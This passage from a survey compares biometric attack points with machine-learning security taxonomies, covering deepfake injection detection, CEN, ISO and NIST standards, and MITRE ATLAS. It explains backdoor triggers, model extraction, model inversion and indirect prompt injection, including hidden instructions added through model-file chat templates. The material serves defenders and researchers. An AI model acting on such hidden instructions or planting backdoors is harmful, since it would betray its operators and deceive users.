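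Six volunteers recorded 36 genuine sessions and 72 attacks, in which two face-swapping programs supplied the video through a virtual camera. The researchers used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well an existing deepfake detector separated attacks from genuine sessions. The AUC is the probability that the detector scores a random attack as more suspicious than a random genuine session, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It was 0.878 while the volunteers held still and 0.988 when averaged over the movements. Li and colleagues had found almost no benefit from movements, but the services they tested mostly checked whether users made the requested movements.

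Covering part of the face with a hand, a challenge that should confuse a face swap, made detection worse against one of the two programs. The AUC was 0.840, compared with 0.910 for holding still. That program had a feature that keeps hands in front of the swapped face, but the researchers did not repeat the test with the feature turned off, so they could not confirm that it was the cause. A challenge chosen because it worked against older software may therefore make detection worse against newer software.

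Responses were also slower in attacks, with a median of 3.6 or 4.0 seconds, depending on the program, compared with 3.1 seconds in genuine sessions. Detecting attacks by response time gave a per-session AUC of only 0.732, and faster hardware could remove much of the difference.

The complete system missed two of the 72 attacks and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions. These rates are rough because the test included only six people. If a bank required users to pass both this system and the virtual camera check at its first setting, and the errors were independent, it would miss only about 0.3% of attacks but reject about 24% of genuine users. The bank could pay staff to review doubtful cases instead of rejecting them, but the staff would have to examine nearly a quarter of genuine users.

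### Standards and rules

The European standards body CEN approved the first formal specification for testing these defenses, CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, in October 2024 and published it the next month. The specification is provisional for three years, and after two years CEN asks its members whether to make it a full European standard.

The specification distinguishes the injection attack instrument, such as a deepfake video, from the injection attack method, such as a virtual camera. A product may defend against the instrument with deepfake detection or against the method with device attestation, and a laboratory that tested only one of these defenses could miss a weakness in the other. Laboratories also have to test whether the product accepts legitimate users.

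*Biometric data injection attack detection* covers only "type 2" attacks. The number probably comes from the matching point 2 on the IBM list and in the ISO/IEC diagram that the list inspired. The specification excludes presentation attacks and the evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms such as secure chips. A buyer who relies on signed capture therefore needs separate evidence that an attacker cannot extract the signing key.

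An international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, is following the European text. ISO's members voted to start the project in December 2024. It went to a joint group from the biometrics and information security committees because injection involves both fields, according to Biometric Update. The group circulated its first working draft, ISO/IEC (2025), in April 2025. In mid-2026 ISO still listed the project as a working draft whose comment period had closed. The testing laboratory iBeta began offering tests against the European specification in June 2026 and expected the international standard in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026). Biometric Update also reports that the FIDO Alliance has added injection to its biometric requirements.

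US federal rules already require defenses. Volume SP 800-63A-4 of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) covers services that verify the identity of new applicants. These services must use technical controls to gain confidence that the media come from a genuine sensor, for instance by checking for virtual cameras or modified phones. They must also analyze all submitted media for signs of forgery and send data only over authenticated, protected channels. If an employee conducts the check by video call, the service must include random requests, such as asking the applicant to move an object between the camera and their face. NIST recommends device attestation or sensor authentication but does not require either.

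NIST's guidelines set a maximum error rate for presentation attacks but not for injected media. A remote service must accept fewer than 7% of impostors' presentation attacks. For injected media, NIST requires services to test their automated image analysis on available forgeries and disclose the miss rates to organizations that rely on them. A service could meet this requirement with a detector that misses half of the forgeries, as long as it disclosed that rate.

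The European standards organization ETSI covers identity proofing in ETSI 119 461. Version 2.1.1 applies to in-person meetings, video calls with an employee and unattended remote checks. According to Biometric Update, this version requires testing of injection attack detection and documented evidence.

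## Machine learning attacks mapped along the pipeline, 2016 to 2026

Since 2016, several general surveys of machine learning security have divided a system into steps, or its life cycle into stages, to show where or when an attacker can interfere. Unlike the biometric standards, such surveys do not use the IBM numbers.

### From a traffic sign to the brakes

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) surveyed attacks on machine learning and the defenses against them in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"). They wanted a threat model of "the entire data pipeline" because earlier models covered learning algorithms in isolation. A revised version of the paper appeared at a security conference in 2018.

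Their pipeline starts with a physical object or action and ends with a physical action. The table shows the steps for their two examples, a self-driving car and a network intrusion detector, and adds a fingerprint reader.

| Step | Self-driving car | Intrusion detector | Fingerprint reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical object or action | Traffic sign | Hostile network traffic | Finger |
| Digital representation | Camera image | Recorded traffic | Fingerprint image |
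| Input features | Array of numbers from 0 to 1 | Packet headers and traffic statistics | List of minutiae |
| Model's output | Probability of each kind of sign | Probability of an attack | Match score |
| Action | The car brakes | Part of the network shuts down | The door opens |

An attacker can manipulate the incoming data, corrupt the model or tamper with the output. This is close to the IBM researchers' approach of 2001, except that the general pipeline has no template database and no channel from a database to the matcher. The models in the other two columns don't need these because they hold everything they have learned in their parameters, whereas a fingerprint matcher needs a template to compare with the new print.

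Attackers at the same place can differ in strength, so Papernot and colleagues add a scale of capabilities. At run time, a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, while a white-box attacker knows something about the model, such as its structure, parameters or training data. During training, the weakest attacker can read the data, stronger ones can add or alter examples, and the strongest can change the learning algorithm. In their intrusion detector example, an insider who has the model and an eavesdropper who sees only the traffic face the same attack surface, but the insider is more dangerous. Uludag's masking experiment had illustrated this earlier with fingerprints.

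The 2018 version, *SoK* by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, adds a trust model, which assigns a level of trust to each party. In one example, a company uses face recognition for logins. Its IT department owns the data, a vendor supplies the software, employees use it, and outsiders may be able to influence its inputs. In this model, an administrator who might take a bribe to enroll an outsider works for the data owner, so a designer has to decide explicitly how far to trust people in that role.

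### Where data flows and when a system learns

Papernot and colleagues use "pipeline" in two senses. One is the route that data takes from the sensor to the action, which describes where an attacker can interfere. The other is the system's history from training to use, which they also call its life cycle, and it describes when an attacker can interfere.

Someone who wears a disguise in front of a camera at an office entrance can affect one decision. If the operator saves the camera's pictures and uses them to retrain the network every month, the same disguise can also affect later decisions about other people. A map of the run-time pipeline would show the same attack point in both cases. An attacker can also interfere with training without going near the camera, by posting mislabeled photographs on a website from which the developer collects training data.

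The IBM diagram of 2001 shows a run-time pipeline. When Bolle and colleagues added the enrollment center in 2002, they treated it as another module. In effect, they added a life-cycle stage to a diagram of locations, because enrollment differs from the rest of the pipeline mainly in when it happens and what the system does with the result.

Some systems learn while in use, which makes the distinction between the two kinds of diagram less clear. Papernot and colleagues warn that an attacker can slowly alter such a model by submitting inputs at run time. The Cagliari researchers' template poisoning worked this way.

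### The NIST taxonomy

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the March 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the life-cycle stage, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The OECD's policy catalogue still listed that edition in May 2026 (*Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2026).

Their main diagram for predictive systems is organized by the attacker's goals rather than by the flow of data. It has a circle for each of three goals: making the system unavailable, making it produce wrong results, and extracting private information. The edge of each circle shows the capabilities an attacker needs to reach that goal. The attacker may control some of the training data, the inputs during use, the model's parameters or the source code, or may only be able to submit queries and read the answers. A sixth entry, the "label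 limit", is a restriction rather than a capability. It describes an attacker who can add training examples but cannot choose their labels.

Several of these capabilities imply where on the IBM list an attack takes place. An attacker who controls the inputs could be at point 1, 2 or 4, and one who controls the model would be at point 3 or 5. The NIST taxonomy does not distinguish between points 1 and 2, although they need different defenses.

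The life-cycle stage is when the attacker acts, which may be long before the harm. Someone who poisons training data to make a model useless acts during training, but users usually notice only after deployment. Backdoor attacks involve both stages, because the attacker plants the trigger during training and presents it to the finished model later. According to Vassilev and colleagues, they are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and later inputs, although an attacker who controls the source code can also plant a backdoor.

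NIST's two stages, training and deployment, are too few for a biometric system. A company may install a face recognition network years after its developer trained it, and then enroll employees every week. Enrollment happens during the network's deployment stage, but it is also a small training stage for each new template. A designer therefore has to apply the NIST stages twice, once to the network and once to the templates.

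The taxonomy also leaves out attacks on the platform where a model runs, such as breaking into its server, because traditional cybersecurity taxonomies already cover them. The IBM researchers included such attacks because an intruder can exploit a weakness in a cable as well as one in the recognition method.

The taxonomy covers generative systems, such as chatbots, separately. This part includes indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the system will read. Vassilev and colleagues list this attack under availability, integrity and privacy because the hidden instructions can compromise any of the three.

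### ATLAS and the order of an attack

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) arranges attacks by a third kind of sequence, the steps of the attacker's operation. Its main categories, called tactics, are the attacker's aims at each step, such as reconnaissance, initial access and impact. Each tactic includes techniques for achieving it. The July 2026 release has 16 tactics, of which 14 are linked to tactics in ATT&CK, MITRE's older knowledge base of ordinary cyberattacks. The other two, "AI Model Access" and "AI Attack Staging", are specific to AI.

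In ATLAS terms, an attacker who wants to deceive a company's face recognition system with patterned glasses might first acquire a similar public model, calculate a pattern that deceives it, and test the pattern on that model. After that, the attacker needs "Physical Environment Access", the technique for reaching a model through the place where it collects its data. Only this last step happens at one of the eight IBM points. The earlier steps take place on the attacker's computer, where the company cannot observe them, and MITRE notes that such offline preparation is difficult to mitigate.

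ATLAS assigns each mitigation to one or more phases of the system's life cycle, which range from understanding the business and its data to monitoring and maintenance. Deepfake detection, for which MITRE gives biometric verification as an example, belongs to four phases: model engineering, model evaluation, deployment, and monitoring and maintenance. A company can look up what to do at a given phase, although ATLAS orders the attacks differently.

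MITRE ATLAS now has monthly releases, and a project with 16 companies helped add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*). Much of the growth concerns language models and agents (AI systems that can act by themselves). Users can filter techniques by maturity, from "Feasible" through "Demonstrated" to "Realized".

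The July release rates "Physical Environment Access" as "Demonstrated", one step below "Realized". But Vassilev and colleagues describe real attacks through the physical environment, in which people wore masks or showed the camera pictures of someone else to claim unemployment benefits. A biometrics specialist who relied on the rating would underestimate how established attacks at the sensor are.

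### The eight points in the newer schemes

The table compares each IBM point with the three newer schemes. A close match means the newer scheme describes roughly the same interference, and a loose match means it covers only some cases or describes a different mechanism.

| Point on the 2001 list | Place in the data pipeline | NIST taxonomy | ATLAS | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fake trait at the sensor | Physical object or action | Evasion, by control of inputs | Physical Environment Access | Close |
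| 2. Replayed signal | Digital representation | Evasion, if the attacker alters the signal | Craft Adversarial Data, if the attacker alters the signal | Loose |
| 3. Overridden feature extractor | Pre-processing | Control of the source code or model | Manipulate AI Model | Close for a neural network, loose for ordinary software |
| 4. Substituted features | Input features | Evasion, by control of inputs | Craft Adversarial Data | Loose |
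| 5. Overridden matcher | Model | Control of the source code or model | Manipulate AI Model | Close for a learned matcher, loose for ordinary software |
| 6. Altered template | None | Poisoning | Training Data Poisoning | Loose |
| 7. Template swapped on its way to the matcher | None | Outside its scope | General cyberattack techniques | Gap |
| 8. Overridden decision | Output and action | Outside its scope | General cyberattack techniques | Close in the pipeline, gap in the NIST taxonomy |

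Point 2 is only a loose match because machine learning researchers usually assume that the attacker has changed the input. An exact recording of a genuine session contains no such change. The Shanghai tax fraud came closer to this assumption because it used animated photographs.

Altering a stored template resembles poisoning training data, since both corrupt information the system later uses to make decisions. An attacker who replaces a template chooses exactly what the system stores for one person, while poisoned data acts through the learning algorithm, so the effect may be weak or unexpected. A database manager can repair a template by restoring the old record, but removing poisoned examples from a training set does not change a model that has already been trained on them.

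The next table starts from the newer schemes and lists four targets that the IBM points cover poorly or not at all.

| Target | NIST taxonomy | ATLAS | Nearest IBM point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Data poisoning | Training Data Poisoning | None |
| Pretrained components | Supply chain attack | AI Supply Chain Compromise, Manipulate AI Model | 3 and 5, loosely |
| The model as something to steal | Model extraction | Extract AI Model | None |
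| Instructions hidden in content | Indirect prompt injection | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | None, although they enter as 1 or 2 would |

Pretrained components are the least clear of the four gaps. MITRE describes manipulated models as behaving normally until they receive selected inputs, much like the Trojan horse that Bolle and colleagues had warned could pass ordinary tests. A Trojan horse of 2002 was a program, and a supplier could sign the genuine program so that customers would notice a substitute. A network's harmful behavior can instead come from its learned weights. If the supplier unknowingly trained the network on poisoned data, the signature on the finished file will still be valid.

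Some newer attacks on model files leave the program and the learned parameters unchanged. In July 2026, for example, MITRE added a technique in which the attacker changes the text templates stored in the same file as a language model. These templates assemble the instructions that the model receives, so an attacker can use them to add hidden instructions.

Model theft mattered little for fingerprint readers, because anyone could buy the matcher. It matters more to a company that sells access to a large model. An attacker can submit many inputs, record the answers and train a copy on them, then use the copy without paying for each query. The attacker can also prepare other attacks by testing inputs on the copy without alerting the owner.

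Hidden instructions have no counterpart in the biometric list because a fingerprint reader does not follow instructions contained in a fingerprint. A language model receives its owner's instructions and the documents it is given as one stream of text, and may act on a sentence in the documents as if the owner had written it. An analyst who drew a pipeline for such a system would mark the incoming documents as an attack point, but would still need to know how language models work to foresee this attack. MITRE recommends, among other defenses, restricting what an agent can do once it has read untrusted data, for example by requiring the user to confirm an action. This limits the damage at the output end of the pipeline, although the attack enters at the input.

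### Three attacks at one sensor

Attack points are most useful if attacks at the same point have something in common that helps a defender. Three attacks at the sensor are a good test of this. The first is a gelatin copy of a finger, as in Matsumoto's experiments. The second, from *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016), is a pair of eyeglass frames printed with a pattern that caused face recognition systems to miss the wearer or recognize someone else. The third is a backdoor trigger, such as subtle makeup that a poisoned network has learned to associate with another person.

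| | Gelatin finger | Printed eyeglass frames | Backdoor trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs first | The victim's fingerprint | Knowledge of the network or a similar one | Influence over the network's training |
| What the sensor records | A copy of the victim's trait | The attacker's face with a calculated pattern | The attacker's face with an ordinary-looking object or makeup |
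| Where the weakness is | The sensor does not distinguish gelatin from skin | The network is too sensitive to the pattern | The network has learned a false association |
| Defense aimed at the weakness | Presentation attack detection | Training the network on such patterns | Checking the training data and the supplier |

The attacks differ in how they raise the victim's match score s(x; θ), where x is what the sensor records and θ is the recognition software's parameters. With the gelatin finger, the attacker makes x resemble the victim's real trait, so a correct matcher should return a high score. With the frames, the attacker leaves θ unchanged and searches for a pattern δ that makes s(x + δ; θ) high, where x is an image of the attacker's own face. With the backdoor, the attacker causes the developer's training to produce different parameters, θ′, so that a trigger t chosen in advance makes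 s(x + t; θ′) high.

A defender could tell the three apart by replacing one part of the system at a time. A sensor that reliably detected gelatin would stop the fake finger but not the frames or the makeup, which are worn on a real face. A new network, trained independently on clean data, would remove the backdoor and probably make the frames work much less often, as happened with the glasses in the Oxford poisoning study. A good gelatin finger would still fool a new matcher, because it carries the victim's minutiae.

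The defenses also have different drawbacks. Vassilev and colleagues consider adversarial training one of the more promising defenses against inputs like the frames. Developers generate deceptive examples during training and teach the model the right answers for them. This takes a lot of computation and usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input and uses the most common answer. It can guarantee that no sufficiently small change would alter the answer, but the guarantee covers only some inputs, and this method also reduces accuracy. Neither defense is aimed at a gelatin finger, which is designed to resemble the real finger as closely as possible.

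Location still matters for some defenses. A guard who watches the sensor and asks people to take off their glasses and show their fingertips could stop two of the attacks without knowing anything about neural networks, and might notice unusual makeup. The location also shows what access the attacker needs during the attack, which in all three cases is no more than an ordinary visitor has. But someone deciding whether to buy a new sensor, retrain the network or change supplier needs to know the weakness as well as the location.

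Only the backdoor begins during training, so classifying by stage separates it from the gelatin finger and the frames but does not separate those two from each other. Vassilev and colleagues write that evasion often involves changes too small for people to notice, but their real examples include more than 80,000 attempts to deceive the identity service ID.me in the second half of 2020, in which people used masks, deepfakes, or pictures and videos of others. A mask that looks like the victim is closer to a gelatin finger than to a barely visible change. The figure covers attempts that the company detected, so it does not measure how often such attacks succeed.

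They add the case of a New Jersey man who, according to prosecutors, wore various wigs to get fake driver's licenses past the same service as part of a $2.5 million fraud. If the licenses carried his own picture, the face matcher correctly matched him to the photo each time, and the failure was in accepting the fake licenses. A manager who read only the label "evasion" might try to improve the matcher, which would not have helped.

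Attackers outside biometrics also commonly use simple methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 samples among these that attackers had deliberately altered by cropping, masking or blurring images instead of using the model to calculate a change.

### Hill climbing and model inversion

Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, recovered recognizable pictures of people from a face recognition model, much as Adler had reconstructed faces from match scores in 2003. The attacker needed only a person's name and access to the model, which returned a confidence score for whether a picture showed that person.

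Both attacks look for an input that the system associates strongly with the victim. Adler's hill climbing can be written as a rule for a change c to the current image x, where s is the match score:

x becomes x + c, if s(x + c) > s(x)

Model inversion can choose the change more efficiently if the attacker knows the model's parameters. If f(x) is the model's confidence that x shows the victim, then

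x becomes x + λ∇f(x)

Here ∇f(x) is the gradient, which gives the change to each pixel that raises the confidence fastest, and λ sets the step size. An attacker who can only submit images has to estimate the gradient, and doing this one pixel at a time would take about 10,000 queries per step for an image of 100 by 100 pixels. Adler avoided this problem by using composite faces, because each trial changed the whole image.

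The attacks recover information from different places. Adler attacked a template, a single stored record that an operator can delete. Fredrikson and colleagues attacked a model trained to recognize a fixed group of people from their photographs, so its parameters retained information about those people even if the developer deleted the photographs. Many current face recognition systems combine the two designs. A network trained on other people's faces produces a description of a face, and a matcher compares it with each enrolled person's template. For enrolled people, such a system is closer to Adler's case because their information is stored in templates.

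In the NIST taxonomy, the category of a hill-climbing attack depends on the attacker's goal. If the attacker wants to be accepted, it is a score-based black-box evasion attack, in which the attacker uses numerical scores to improve an input. If the attacker wants to see the victim's face, it is a privacy attack, even though the queries may be identical. Both attacks are possible because the attacker can read the score as it leaves the matcher, so an analyst who classified attacks by location would find the same cause for both.

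Both groups also tested rounding as a defense. Fredrikson and colleagues found that a system could avoid their attack by reporting only rounded confidence values, with little loss of usefulness. Adler had already demonstrated a way around rounding in 2004. His experiment used a different kind of system, so it does not prove that rounding would fail against model inversion, but it is a good reason to test rounding against an attacker who adapts to it. Vassilev and colleagues recommend adaptive tests for defenses against evasion, after researchers used adaptive attacks to defeat 13 published defenses in a single study.

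### Evidence of influence

The later writers' citations and their accounts of where their work came from are better evidence of borrowing between the two fields than similar diagrams and attacks, which do not establish it.

In the 2016 version, Papernot and colleagues write that they expand on earlier threat models for machine learning, citing the 2006 paper by Barreno and colleagues and an earlier paper of their own. Entries 10 to 116 of their reference list include nothing by Ratha, Connell, Bolle or Matsumoto, and the first nine belong to the general introduction to machine learning. They also cite Sharif's work on eyeglass frames and Fredrikson's on model inversion, so they were aware of attacks on face recognition.

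The Cagliari researchers could have been a link, since they used the IBM attack points in a machine learning framework in their 2015 review. Papernot and colleagues cite several other papers by Biggio, on attacks against spam filters, malware detectors and general learning algorithms, but not that review. This is fairly strong evidence that they did not take their pipeline from the IBM list through that review, though a less direct influence, such as a lecture or a conversation, remains possible.

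In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) date the first research on attacks against machine learning to 2004, when researchers deceived spam filters by making small changes to emails. They reject the common belief that this research began in 2014 with deceptive images for deep neural networks, and add that Matsumoto's fake fingers came "even earlier". If fake fingers count, the history should begin earlier still, since van der Putte and Keuning had deceived six fingerprint sensors by 2000.

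The passage credits biometrics with an early experiment but not with the attack-point model. Biggio and Roli's threat model in *Wild Patterns* describes an attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, and has no numbered attack points. Biggio had used attack points to describe biometric systems two years earlier, but he and Roli did not use them in their general account of machine learning.

Vassilev and colleagues instead trace evasion to theoretical work from 1988 and spam filter studies from 2004, and poisoning to attacks in 2006 on programs that learn to recognize computer worms. Neither account starts with biometrics. A short history is weaker evidence than a reference list, because writers can use a source without presenting it as an origin. Missing citations also mean less in a field this large. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,000 papers posted online between 2021 and July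 2024, and no taxonomy could cite them all.

Nalini Ratha links the two fields because he later worked on attacks against deep face recognition and co-wrote a 2018 conference paper on the subject with Gaurav Goswami and others. That paper came too late to have influenced the 2016 pipeline, and an author who works in two fields does not necessarily use the same diagram in both.

There is direct evidence that ATLAS has a different origin. MITRE (2021) states in its release notes that 14 of the 16 tactics at the launch in June 2021 came from ATT&CK, so the sequence of tactics comes from the study of ordinary network intrusions.

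Ordinary security practice could also explain the resemblance between the IBM list and the pipeline. In data-flow threat modeling, engineers draw the parts of a system that process or store data, connect them with arrows, and ask what an attacker could do at each part and each arrow. Two teams that independently use this method on similar systems will produce similar diagrams. For a biometric system, the eight IBM points are the four parts (sensor, feature extractor, matcher and template database), the three arrows between them, and the arrow to the application. Applying the method to a self-driving car gives something like the pipeline of Papernot and colleagues. The component-by-component risk analyses of machine learning that appeared around 2020 follow the same logic.

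A feature is evidence of direct descent only if the common method does not explain it. The ISO/IEC diagram for presentation attacks has two such features, a credit to earlier work and matching numbers. The 2016 pipeline has no numbered points and no template database, and its authors name a different source for their threat model.
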